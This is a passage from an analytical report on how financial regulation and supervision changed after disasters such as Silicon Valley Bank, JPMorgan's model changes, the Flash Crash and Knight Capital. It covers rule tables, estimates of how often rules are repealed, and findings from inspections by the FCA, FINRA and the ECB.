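The 2023 review blamed the bank's managers first, but also criticised the Federal Reserve's supervisors for acting slowly and its policymakers for loosening rules and encouraging lighter supervision after 2018. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) likewise found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's rapid growth.

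In June 2023, Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for an independent review of that year's bank failures. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that internal staff had carried out the earlier review quickly and with a limited scope. A consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, is conducting the new one. Bowman (2026) announced the firm's early conclusions on 18 September in *Initial findings from independent review of Silicon Valley Bank*. The firm blamed a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisory staff and dispersed decision-making, and rejected deregulation as a cause (Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*).

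This conclusion suits officials who favour lighter rules, and the review's independence is in dispute. Campbell (2026) reported doubts about it in June in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. In July, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) suggested that the review might count as government waste, since at least three official reviews already existed. Campbell (2026) reported in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the September report mostly assessed those three reviews and left new findings for later.

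The reviews agree, however, that supervisors saw the problem and did not make the bank fix it. In October, Bowman said that supervisors had known of the bank's major vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed (EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*), which means by June 2022, two months after the bank changed its assumption. Officials who disagree about deregulation have no obvious shared motive to invent this point, so it deserves more weight than each side's explanations for it. On 30 November, Bowman told Congress that the review was informing a restructuring of supervision (EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*). That change is too recent to judge whether it will last.

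### Rule, firm or enforcement

Both banks were already covered by written guidance when they changed their models. US regulators issued guidance on model risk in April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan changed its model, and in separate guidance from 2010 they had asked banks to document and support the assumptions in their interest-rate models. A lack of written guidance is therefore a weak explanation for the changes.

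The details of the principles may have mattered more. Forensic Legibility, a website of case studies, argues that JPMorgan's process tested whether the new model was defensible but gave too little weight to who had proposed it. The office wanted a lower number, and it chose when to ask for the new model. Even honest modellers can mislead a bank under those conditions. Suppose a desk's true risk is $100 million, its limit is $90 million, and any reasonable model is equally likely to estimate $80 million or $120 million. A single model will show the breach half the time. If the desk may order a new model whenever the estimate is over the limit, up to three times, the final model will show the breach only one time in 16.

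A bank could remove much of this temptation by adjusting the limit whenever it changes the model. If a new model halves the risk estimate for the same portfolio, the bank halves the limit, and the desk remains in breach until it sells something or senior managers openly decide to allow more risk. Running both models side by side for some months would also expose large differences between their estimates. Neither step would have been expensive for JPMorgan, but somebody would have had to insist on them against the office's wishes.

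Most of the failure seems to lie with the firms and with enforcement. JPMorgan's reviewers attached a condition to their approval, and nobody checked that the office met it. Silicon Valley Bank used an assumption that its own history could not support. Supervisors had information about both banks and the authority to ask hard questions. A more detailed rule might have made those questions easier to ask, particularly for an examiner facing a confident bank, but someone would still have had to ask them.

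Two cases cannot show how common the practice is. Banks revise models often, sometimes because a breach has exposed a real error, and a revision that correctly lowers an estimate is unlikely to be investigated. To find out whether changes made during a breach are worse than others, a researcher would need a list of all model changes at a group of banks, with the dates of any breaches and the later losses. The ten-year gap also does not show that banks forgot JPMorgan's lesson, because Silicon Valley Bank was a different firm with a different kind of model and had never made JPMorgan's promises.

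## The record of rules: what was adopted after each disaster and what survives

Rules are the easiest part of the record to follow because regulators publish them and date each change, though written guidance did not stop JPMorgan Chase or Silicon Valley Bank from changing a model that showed a breach. The table lists fifteen rules that regulators, lawmakers or exchanges wrote or proposed after disasters between 1987 and 2021. The delay runs from the disaster to the month when firms first had to follow the rule. The statuses include changes through the end of 2025, except for the US guidance on models.

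| Disaster | Rule | Took effect | Delay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of October 1987 | Market-wide trading halts in US shares | October 1988 | 1 year | In force, with new triggers since 2013 |
| Crash of October 1987 | New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) curbs on program trading | August 1990 | 2 years 10 months | NYSE repealed them in November 2007 |
| LTCM, September 1998 | Basel Committee paper on dealing with highly leveraged funds | January 1999 | 4 months | Fuller guidelines replaced it in December 2024 |
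| Crisis of September 2008 | SR 11-7, US guidance on model risk | April 2011 | 2 years 7 months | Regulators rescinded it in April 2026 and issued a looser text |
| Crisis of September 2008 | Stress tests of large US banks | October 2012 | 4 years 1 month | In force, but Congress narrowed them in May 2018 |
| Crisis of September 2008 | Basel market-risk standard | Not yet in the US, EU or UK | Over 18 years | Agreed in January 2016, then postponed repeatedly |
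| Flash Crash, May 2010 | Ban on stub quotes | December 2010 | 7 months | In force |
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | SEC market access rule | July 2011 | 1 year 2 months | In force |
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | Price limits on single stocks | April 2013 | 2 years 11 months | In force, and permanent since 2019 |
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | EU rules on algorithmic trading | January 2018 | 7 years 8 months | In force |
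| Flash Crash, May 2010 | Consolidated audit trail | June 2020 | 10 years 1 month | In force, but the SEC narrowed it in February 2025 |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Regulation SCI | November 2015 | 3 years 3 months | In force; the SEC withdrew a proposed extension in June 2025 |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | CFTC's Regulation AT | Never | None | Proposed in 2015, withdrawn in 2020 |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | CFTC principles for electronic trading | January 2021 | 8 years 5 months | In force |
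| Archegos, March 2021 | SEC reporting of large swap positions | Never | None | Proposed in December 2021, withdrawn in June 2025 |

The link between disasters and rules is sometimes weak. The SEC proposed the market access rule in January 2010, four months before the Flash Crash. Regulation SCI was also a response to the Flash Crash and to several failures at exchanges. Regulators probably would have written some of these rules anyway, though perhaps later or in a weaker form.

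### The trading rules

Seven of the twelve rules that took effect did so within three years of the disaster. The quickest were either guidance, which needs no new systems, or small changes to exchange rules, such as the ban on stub quotes. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had to post prices at all times, and some met that duty with stub quotes, such as offers to buy at a penny. In the Flash Crash, sell orders reached those offers and some shares traded at a penny. The SEC approved the ban within six months.

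Price limits on single stocks took longer because every exchange had to apply them together. Each stock may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. Before these limits took effect, investors had some protection from a simpler version that the exchanges ran from June 2010.

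The slowest of these reforms was the consolidated audit trail, a database that records every order in US shares and options. The SEC wanted it because its staff had needed months to reconstruct trading on the afternoon of the May 2010 flash crash. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build it, and in 2016 it approved their plan. Brokers sent their first reports in June 2020. Less than five years later, after years of complaints about privacy and hacking, the SEC excused brokers from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers.

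The oldest rule on the list has lasted partly because the exchanges kept adjusting it. Under the 1988 rule, a 250-point fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, then about 12%, stopped trading for an hour. As share prices rose, 250 points became a much smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the triggers, but too slowly, and on 27 October 1997 a fall of about 7% closed the market early. They switched to percentages in 1998. Under the thresholds in force since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

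The NYSE's curbs on program trading also had a trigger fixed in points, so they became stricter as the market rose. When the Dow moved 50 points from the previous day's close, the curbs restricted traders who bought shares and sold futures against them, or the reverse. Fifty points was about 1.7% of the index in 1990 and about half a percent by early 1999, when the exchange changed the trigger to roughly 2%. In 2007 the exchange, which had wanted the curbs in the first place, told the SEC that they meant less than when it had written them, and the SEC let it drop them.

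Regulation SCI requires exchanges, clearing houses and the largest off-exchange trading venues to test their systems, plan for failures and report outages to the SEC. It does not cover ordinary brokers' order routers, the kind of system that failed at Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the rule to the largest brokers. In June 2025, under a new chairman, it withdrew that proposal and 13 others, including one that would have made investors report very large swap positions like those Archegos held. The withdrawal left Regulation SCI unchanged, so the extension counts as a reform that was never adopted rather than one that lapsed.

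The CFTC's Regulation AT would have gone further by requiring trading firms to install limits on their orders and a way to cancel them all at once. Some firms would also have had to register and let the CFTC see their source code without a subpoena. The source-code clause drew the strongest opposition. The CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in 2020 and adopted three principles in its place. These require futures exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, but let the exchanges choose the rules. In the EU, by contrast, trading firms themselves have had to test their algorithms and keep a kill switch since 2018, under a law that also took effect a year late.

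### The bank rules

The Basel market-risk standard replaces value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed the value-at-risk figure. This closes the gap that the Goldman Sachs analysts had pointed out in 1996. The Basel Committee agreed the standard in January 2016 and wanted it in force by January 2019, but moved that date to 2022 and then, during the pandemic, to 2023. Each country must apply the standard separately. Canada and Japan went ahead. US regulators proposed their version in July 2023, met strong opposition from banks, and did not finish it. The EU then postponed its own start to January 2027, partly so that its banks would not face stricter rules than their American competitors.

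Stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession, began as an emergency measure in early 2009 and became a regular requirement in October 2012. In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks must run their own tests from $10 billion to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve then moved most banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets to a test that it runs every second year. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed and had never taken the Federal Reserve's test.

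### How US guidance on models changed

SR 11-7 was a Supervision and Regulation (SR) letter from the Federal Reserve to its examiners and banks, with the guidance attached. The OCC issued the same text, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The guidance, written after the 2008 crisis, expanded OCC guidance from May 2000 that had dealt mainly with validation.

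On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which cut the main guidance from 21 pages to 12. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the related documents they rescinded the same day, including the OCC's handbook on model risk, its 1997 advice on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
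|---|---|---|
| Which banks | All that the Federal Reserve and OCC supervised, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion of assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex ones; leaves out simple arithmetic, as in spreadsheets, and software that follows fixed rules |
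| Who validates | Generally people who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the result | People with enough independence to stay objective; rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Use before validation | Possible where validation is not feasible, for instance for lack of data | Possible in some circumstances, such as an urgent business need |
| Review | Every model at least once a year | Depends on the model |
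| If a bank ignores the guidance | No consequence stated | No supervisory criticism |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. In 2011 the regulators also let model builders do part of the validation if an independent party reviewed it, and they wanted examiners to judge independence "by actions and outcomes". They allowed a model to be used before validation because of a lack of data "or other limitations", a phrase managers could have interpreted broadly. The new text still includes a warning about conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who check them.

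The changes could matter in a case like JPMorgan's. Its investment office pressed the reviewers for a quick decision on a model that would end its limit breach. Under the 2026 text, an office could call that an urgent business need, but the bank would still have to consider the model's weaknesses, inform the people affected and choose suitable controls. In 2012 the office never met such a condition.

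The regulators also dropped several passages that closely fit JPMorgan's failure. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that favours them, and described spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk. It also asked banks that adjust a model to test the old and new versions against actual outcomes, and to reconsider the change if the new version did no better. JPMorgan's faulty spreadsheets fed a value-at-risk model, which SR 26-2 still covers, so an examiner could object to them, but would have to argue from general principles instead of citing specific passages.

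The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance is clearer than the earlier text about which models matter most. It asks banks to rank models by their purpose and how much depends on them, and generally treats those that manage a bank's financial risks as more important. Both JPMorgan's model and Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption would rank high. Banks could spend less time on yearly reviews of trivial models and more on models like these, but the guidance leaves that choice to them. It also no longer mentions directors' duty to keep model risk within their tolerance.

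### What happens to a bank that ignores the guidance

The promise not to criticise banks for departing from guidance was largely in place before SR 26-2, though it looks like the largest change. In 2021 the agencies adopted rules that bar examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from supervisory guidance, and SR 26-2 cites those rules. A footnote preserves the power to act against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of models. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds the word "alone", so that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism, which leaves examiners more room, at least in tone.

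The footnote's effect depends on what examiners may call unsafe. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule that limits when examiners may send a bank a Matter Requiring Attention, a formal finding that the bank must fix. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said that examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks" (OCC (2026)). Guidance on models is mostly about process and documentation. A missing validation causes no loss until the model turns out to be wrong, so examiners may now find it hard to raise early. The rule could also stop examiners from filling their reports with trivia, which the Federal Reserve's own officials complained about after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

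Gould also said the changes would help the new approach to supervision last. Reformers who loosen rules also need their changes to last, and the OCC addressed this by writing its approach into a binding rule, which a successor can't cancel with a letter.

### The agencies' reasons and their critics

The agencies said they issued the new guidance because of their experience since 2011, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. They argued that a practice that suits one bank may be wrong for another. They had already begun to relax the old text for small banks. In a 2025 bulletin, quoted in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate models every year. The agencies' argument is reasonable, because although the 2011 text allowed simpler practices at small banks, a bank that fears its examiner will tend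 to do everything the guidance lists.

Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy, advised banks that, despite the change, validators should still have the stature to force timely repairs, and internal auditors should check whether the validation team is independent enough to challenge a model's owners. Advisers who sell model reviews have an interest in that conclusion. If banks follow the advice, their practice could outlast the rule, but it is too soon to tell.

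The sharpest criticism concerns generative AI. The agencies left it out of the new guidance because it is new and changing quickly, and said that each bank's risk management should decide how to control it. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old guidance suited language models poorly, but objects that the regulators removed one framework without supplying another. It gives the example of several AI agents working in a chain, where one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input and no single model has a named owner.

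That article also says that banks had to treat SR 11-7 as binding because GAO concluded in 2019 that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. GAO's opinion meant only that the Federal Reserve should have submitted the letter to Congress. It did not change the letter's force over banks, because the Act defines a rule broadly enough to include much agency guidance.

Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the agencies. It argues that nobody can fully validate a system before use if its vendor keeps updating it and staff keep finding new uses for it. It adds that going without a model is also a risk, for example if slow approval keeps a bank from using AI to find security flaws in its software while criminals do so freely. This is a good argument against applying the 2011 checks unchanged, but it does not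 explain why the agencies set no interim minimum requirement, such as a list of the AI systems in use and who is responsible for each.

Most banks had found a way around the old guidance before it was withdrawn. Journalists at the trade publication Risk.net reported that most banks did not validate Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, because they classed it as a productivity tool and not a model. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* names Bank of America and Goldman Sachs as exceptions that validated such systems by default. It also quotes Krishan Kumar Sharma, a senior model-risk manager at Citi, who concedes that validating generative AI is difficult but wants banks to do it anyway and to have people review what the systems produce. When rules apply only to models, firms have a reason to call a system something else, much as Archegos moved its bets from shares to swaps when only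 the shares had a minimum margin.

Supervisors have since filled part of the gap. By June 2026 examiners were asking banks about their use of AI in routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its examiners, in which it calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. Examiners are to look at what a system may do, who can stop it and how the bank would recover from a failure. The OCC (2026) suggests that banks rank systems by the harm they could do. It notes that a simple rule-following program with power to start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts text. SR 26-2's definition of a model excludes such simple software. The framework creates no enforceable standards (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026),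 and the OCC expects to revise it regularly.

### Britain and Canada

Two other countries tightened their guidance while the US loosened its. The Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 applies to British banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. A named senior manager must answer for model risk, so an individual as well as the bank can face consequences for a failure. The authority asks for validation independent of the model's builders and owners, and expects banks to consider the extra risks of AI models.

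Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published a new version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The earlier version covered banks and other deposit-takers. The new one also covers insurers and includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. It takes effect on 1 May 2027.

Neither document followed a disaster in its own country on the scale of the American ones. All three sets of regulators watched the same technology spread, and two concluded that it needed more guidance. Large banks that operate in London or Toronto as well as New York will have to meet the stricter standards in part of their business. Some may find it cheaper to keep one standard everywhere, which would preserve much of SR 11-7 in practice, but banks that operate only in the US don't have that reason to keep it.

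### How often rules disappear

The dates above are enough to calculate a removal rate, which is the number of removals divided by the years of observation. Twelve of the fifteen rules took effect, and the observation period for each runs from its effective date until its removal or December 2026. This assumes that the trading and bank rules were not repealed in 2026.

Two judgements affect the result. SR 11-7 counts as repealed because the regulators cancelled it and replaced it with a weaker text. The Basel Committee's 1999 paper does not count as repealed because its replacement requires more, so its years are counted only until December 2024. In the right-hand column, a rule's years also end when it is first weakened.

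| Rule | Years until repeal | Years until repeal or weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halts | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Program trading curbs | 17.3 (repealed) | 17.3 (repealed) |
| Basel paper of 1999 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| SR 11-7 | 15.0 (repealed) | 15.0 (repealed) |
| Bank stress tests | 14.2 | 5.6 (weakened) |
| Stub quote ban | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Market access rule | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Single-stock limits | 13.7 | 13.7 |
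| EU algorithmic trading rules | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Consolidated audit trail | 6.5 | 4.7 (weakened) |
| Regulation SCI | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| CFTC principles | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Total | 188.1 | 177.7 |

Counting repeals only, the rate is 2 ÷ 188.1 = 0.0106, or about 1.1% a year. If the rate is the same every year, the chance that a rule survives t years is

S(t) = exp(−rate × t)

For ten years that gives exp(−0.0106 × 10) = exp(−0.106), or about 90%. For twenty years it gives about 81%.

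If weakening is also counted, the rate doubles to 4 ÷ 177.7 = 0.0225, or about 2.3% a year. A rule's chance of lasting ten years is then exp(−0.225), or about 80%, and its chance of lasting twenty is about 64%.

These figures leave out the three rules that never took effect in the countries concerned. If 12 in 15 is a fair guide, a rule proposed after a disaster has an 80% chance of taking effect. Its chance of taking effect and then lasting ten years without being repealed or weakened is about 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The Basel standard may still take effect, which would raise the estimate.

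These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on only two repeals, or four events if weakenings are included. The usual 95% range for two events in 188 years is about 0.1% to 3.8% a year, which puts a rule's chance of surviving ten years anywhere from 68% to 99%. With weakenings included, the range is 56% to 94%. A single judgement can also change the result substantially. The count leaves out the exchanges' 1996 decision to halve the length of market-wide halts, because by then a much smaller percentage fall would trigger a halt. Including it would give five events in about 147 years, a rate of 3.4% a year, and a ten-year survival chance of 71%. Treating SR 11-7 as weakened rather than repealed would leave only one repeal and a 95% chance of avoiding repeal for ten years.

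The uncertainty is wider still, because the events were not independent. The SEC cut back the audit trail, withdrew the swap-reporting proposal and abandoned the extension of Regulation SCI within five months of one another, and the bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 the following spring. All four changes came under one US administration, and Congress had narrowed the stress tests in 2018, during the same president's first term. A rule's risk of removal may stay low for years and then jump when a government that wants lighter regulation takes office, in which case a yearly average doesn't describe any actual year well.

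A rule's age may also affect its chance of repeal. The two repeals among the twelve rules came at 15 and 17 years, although the rules' first ten years account for 111 of the 188 rule-years in the count. This fits the idea that reforms become vulnerable once people have forgotten the disaster, but even with a constant repeal rate, both repeals would come after the tenth year about one time in six. The two weakenings both came within six years, which is evidence against the idea.

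## Inspections: what supervisors found in firms years later

A rule can stay in force for fifteen years while some of the firms it covers ignore it, and inspections can reveal this. Supervisors in Britain, the US and the euro area inspected firms about seven to fifteen years after the disasters that prompted the rules. They found that trading firms mostly had the required controls, but that many had set, tested or documented them badly. They found more serious faults in banks' models.

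### British trading firms in 2018 and 2025

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading took effect in January 2018, and Britain kept them after it left the EU. They require firms to run five kinds of check on orders before the orders reach the market:

- limits on market and credit risk
- limits on the size and value of orders
- limits on the number of messages a firm sends
- a throttle that pauses a strategy after repeated trades until a person restarts it
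- price collars, which block orders priced too far from the market

A firm must also have a kill switch and assess its own compliance every year.

The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) drew on reviews of trading firms, investment banks and investment managers before the deadline. FCA staff interviewed traders, researchers and software developers, and met risk and compliance staff. All the firms reviewed already had controls in all five areas, though the FCA did not say how many firms that was. The rules therefore can't be the only reason for those controls, though firms could read the detailed text from July 2016 and may have installed some in advance. There is no comparison group to show how much the rules contributed, because they applied to every such firm from the same day.

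The quality of the controls varied widely. Some firms limited the number of messages they sent per day, while others limited the number per 15 minutes. Suppose a firm normally sends 3.4 million orders over an eight-and-a-half-hour day, or 100,000 every 15 minutes, and sets its limit at twice the normal level. A faulty router sending 600 orders a second, as Citigroup's did in 2021, would take more than three hours to reach the daily limit but less than six minutes to reach the 15-minute limit.

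The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. Staff read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, asked for more data and met some of the firms.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on orders before trading | All firms had them, but some were basic | All firms had adequate ones |
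| Deciding which changes to an algorithm need fresh testing | Firms had difficulty showing how they decided | Most had a clear and consistent definition |
| List of algorithms in use | Some firms could give only general descriptions | Most had a complete list |
| Documentation | Poor on many occasions | Out of date or missing at some firms |
| Compliance staff | Knowledge and involvement varied considerably | Knowledge and involvement still varied |

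The 2018 review cited Knight Capital as a reason to install software in a controlled way. By 2025 firms were introducing algorithms slowly and in phases, and some first sent small pilot trades to see how an algorithm behaved. At many firms, an order that failed a check could not leave the firm's server. Testing was less consistent, as some firms tried their algorithms against only a narrow range of market conditions, and some tested without a written policy. A few self-assessments omitted parts of the rules, such as training for compliance staff.

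Part of the improvement may come from the change in the sample. The 2018 reviews included firms that did not specialise in algorithmic trading, and the FCA found that senior managers at some of them knew too little about it. Leaving such firms out would make the results look better even if no firm had changed. The 2025 review did not cover bank-owned firms such as Citigroup's London trading firm.

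Ten firms is also a small sample. If a quarter of all principal trading firms had inadequate checks, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. The FCA picked a mix of large, medium and small firms and didn't claim to have chosen them at random.

More seriously, the 2025 findings describe the design, ownership and testing of controls, but not how often staff overrode them or whether anyone had used a kill switch. Reviewers could have confirmed that Goldman Sachs had circuit breakers in 2013 without learning that staff would lift them during an incident.

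The FCA gave all ten firms feedback. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), it also required two of them to provide attestations (formal confirmations that a firm has done what it should). By September 2025, the month after it published the review, it had not sent any firm a further data request on the subject.

### US brokers and the market access rule

The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to limit their orders, but no specific guidance sets the appropriate limit (Mondaq, 2024). A broker therefore uses its own business judgment and should be ready to explain its choice.

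Examiners from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, have often found limits that brokers could not justify. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* (2017) described a broker that gave individual traders at a sister company buying power of hundreds of millions of dollars each, and several billion in total, with no data to support the amounts. Another broker's order-size check was triggered only when an order reached five times the security's average daily volume. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* (2018) reported a credit limit of several billion dollars, which would have stopped almost nothing, for a client that used hundreds of thousands of dollars a day on average.

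Some controls in the 2017 findings took effect too late. One broker's system blocked a customer's orders only after the customer had sent one that exceeded its credit limit. In principle, a customer that had used $9 million of a $10 million limit could have sent an order for $500 million, and the system would have blocked only the next one.

Other controls did not keep up with changes in the business. Some brokers installed them to comply with the rule but did not extend them to bond-trading platforms they joined later. Controls can become inadequate this way without anyone removing or loosening them.

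FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its oversight report of December 2025, lists most of the same problems.

| Problem | December 2017 | December 2018 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits that the broker could not justify | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| No proper procedure for temporary changes to limits | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Too much reliance on outside vendors' controls | Listed | Listed | Listed |
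| Failure to look at controls or exposures in total | Listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Price checks that miss some kinds of order | Listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Weak testing, or no record of the yearly review | Listed | Not listed | Listed |

By December 2025 the rule had applied for more than 14 years. The recurring problem with temporary changes matters most for durability, because a broker that raises a limit for one busy day and forgets to lower it has permanently weakened the control. Citigroup did much the same with its price-move threshold.

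The lists are nevertheless weak evidence that brokers have failed to improve. FINRA does not say how many brokers had each problem, so a listed problem could be rare or widespread, and the brokers may differ each year. The 2018 and 2025 texts describe the failure to reset temporary limits in almost the same words, which could mean that examiners keep finding it or that FINRA reused the sentence.

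A topic's absence from the lists is not reliable evidence of progress either. FINRA warns that a topic dropped from the report may still matter, and its 2017 report was not a comprehensive summary of what examiners saw, according to JD Supra. The full reports might settle these questions, but FINRA sends each one only to the broker concerned.

Examinations can also come too late. In 2017 FINRA examined every broker at least once every four years, and many of them more often (FINRA (2017)). Knight's loss came about a year after the market access rule first applied, so an examiner on a four-year cycle would have had about a one in four chance of reaching the firm in time.

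The SEC's enforcement cases name the firm and describe its controls in detail, but investigators often arrive only after a failure that the whole market has seen. The SEC penalized both Knight and Goldman after such failures. Brokers with equally weak controls but no public failure are less likely to appear in these cases.

### The European Central Bank's review of bank models

Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, with supervisors' approval. After the 2007 to 2009 financial crisis, regulators worried that banks' models gave different answers for similar risks. In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's most important banks, began reviewing these models. Between 2017 and 2019 its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the assets under its direct supervision.

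The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reported more than 5,800 deficiencies, about 29 per investigation. About 30% were severe, meaning they had or could have a high impact on matters such as the bank's capital or its control of risk.

| What the model estimates | Investigations | How often inspectors found a severe problem |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on loans to households and small firms | 85 | 67% for the chance of default; 95% for the share lost after a default |
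| Losses on loans to larger companies and financial institutions | 76 | 96% for these two estimates together |
| Losses from market moves | 31 | About 60% for the value-at-risk method |
| Losses if a trading partner defaults | 8 | 60% for validation and governance |

Large companies rarely default, so banks have few cases from which to estimate losses. Inspectors found that some banks had not based their estimates on actual losses or on data about similar borrowers. Rating agencies had a similar problem with mortgage securities before 2007.

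Validation was weak in many places. The ECB separately reviewed how banks governed their models, and most of its findings concerned the work of validation teams, the rollout of models across the bank and the handling of model changes. Every bank in that part of the review received recommendations. The ECB still concluded that banks could keep using their own models if they fixed the faults.

The review raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the amount covered by the investigated models. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets, each multiplied by a weight for its riskiness, and supervisors compare a bank's capital with this total. The increase made the same capital smaller relative to risk-weighted assets, but the €275 billion was not a loss or a sum that banks had to raise.

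Take a hypothetical bank with €14 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, €45 billion of which come from models in the review. Its capital ratio is 14%. If the review adds 12% to the €45 billion, the total rises by €5.4 billion:

14 ÷ 105.4 = 13.3%

The example bank has lost no money, but its capital ratio has fallen by about 0.7 percentage points. To get back to 14%, it would need about €760 million of extra capital, or it could shrink its lending. Among actual banks, the average fall was 0.71 points and the median was 0.51, so the ratios of some banks fell much further than most. At a 14% ratio, €275 billion of risk-weighted assets requires €38.5 billion of capital.

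The ECB's (2021) explanation for the increase, that banks "held more risks than they previously estimated", is only partly fair. Some deficiencies arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently or because nobody had given banks clear guidance, so a bank could have done what its previous supervisor wanted and still been found deficient.

The net increase would probably have appeared even if banks' errors had been equally common in both directions, as one would expect of innocent mistakes. The ECB stepped in at once whenever a fault made a bank's capital requirement too low, but it had less reason to hurry when a fault made the requirement too high.

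The ECB's choice of credit models also affects the results. It couldn't inspect them all, so it picked those that covered the most lending and those whose performance already looked doubtful. A 96% rate of severe findings in that group doesn't mean that 96% of all such models had severe faults. For market risk, the ECB reviewed nearly every approved model, so those results are more representative. *Risk.net* counted 900 issues at 31 banks in *ECB’s Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks’ market risk models*, more than a quarter of them severe. Fixing them added only €11 billion of the €275 billion.

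The ECB's binding decisions put more pressure on banks to act than FINRA's summaries or US guidance on models did. The ECB planned 253 such decisions, and 74% of them contained a limitation, which restricts how a bank may use a model or adds to the capital it must hold. A limitation stays until the ECB confirms that the bank has fixed the fault, so a bank that delays may face the restriction or extra capital requirement for longer. JPMorgan's investment office, by contrast, lost nothing by ignoring the condition its model reviewers had set.

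The level of detail in the rules affected what supervisors could demand. Where the rules let banks design their own approach, the ECB often asked for better documents, analysis or justification. Where the rules were specific, as with the calculation of default rates, it was more likely to make the bank change the calculation. This supports the idea that more detailed rules make it easier for examiners to challenge a bank, though such rules can also force a bank to change a good model.

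Banks had 12 to 18 months to carry out more than 40% of the ECB's orders, and longer for about a third. When the ECB published the results in April 2021, it was still issuing some of the decisions. Only a second inspection of the same models could test its prediction of long-lasting benefits.

### Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses models to decide which securities to buy and sell for its clients. In January 2025 it settled SEC charges that it had failed to reasonably address known weaknesses in those models. Its staff had recognised the weaknesses years before the firm fixed them. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties (SEC (2025)), more than seven times Knight's penalty.

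In September 2025 the SEC charged Jian Wu, who had developed models at Two Sigma, with secretly manipulating at least 14 of them between November 2021 and August 2023 to increase his pay. He had created or helped create all 14, according to FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* (2025). If the allegations are true, he altered working models for 21 months without the firm stopping him. The US guidance calling for independent validation covered banks, not investment advisers, so the SEC relied on the duty an adviser owes its clients.

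Unlike Knight, Two Sigma already knew that something was wrong. An inspection could have forced it to act sooner, but only if someone at the firm had told the inspectors about the problem or shown them the right records. The SEC also charged Two Sigma with violating the whistleblower protection rule. A firm that discourages staff from talking to regulators makes inspections less likely to uncover what those staff know.

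## Statistical studies: do firms do better after a disaster?

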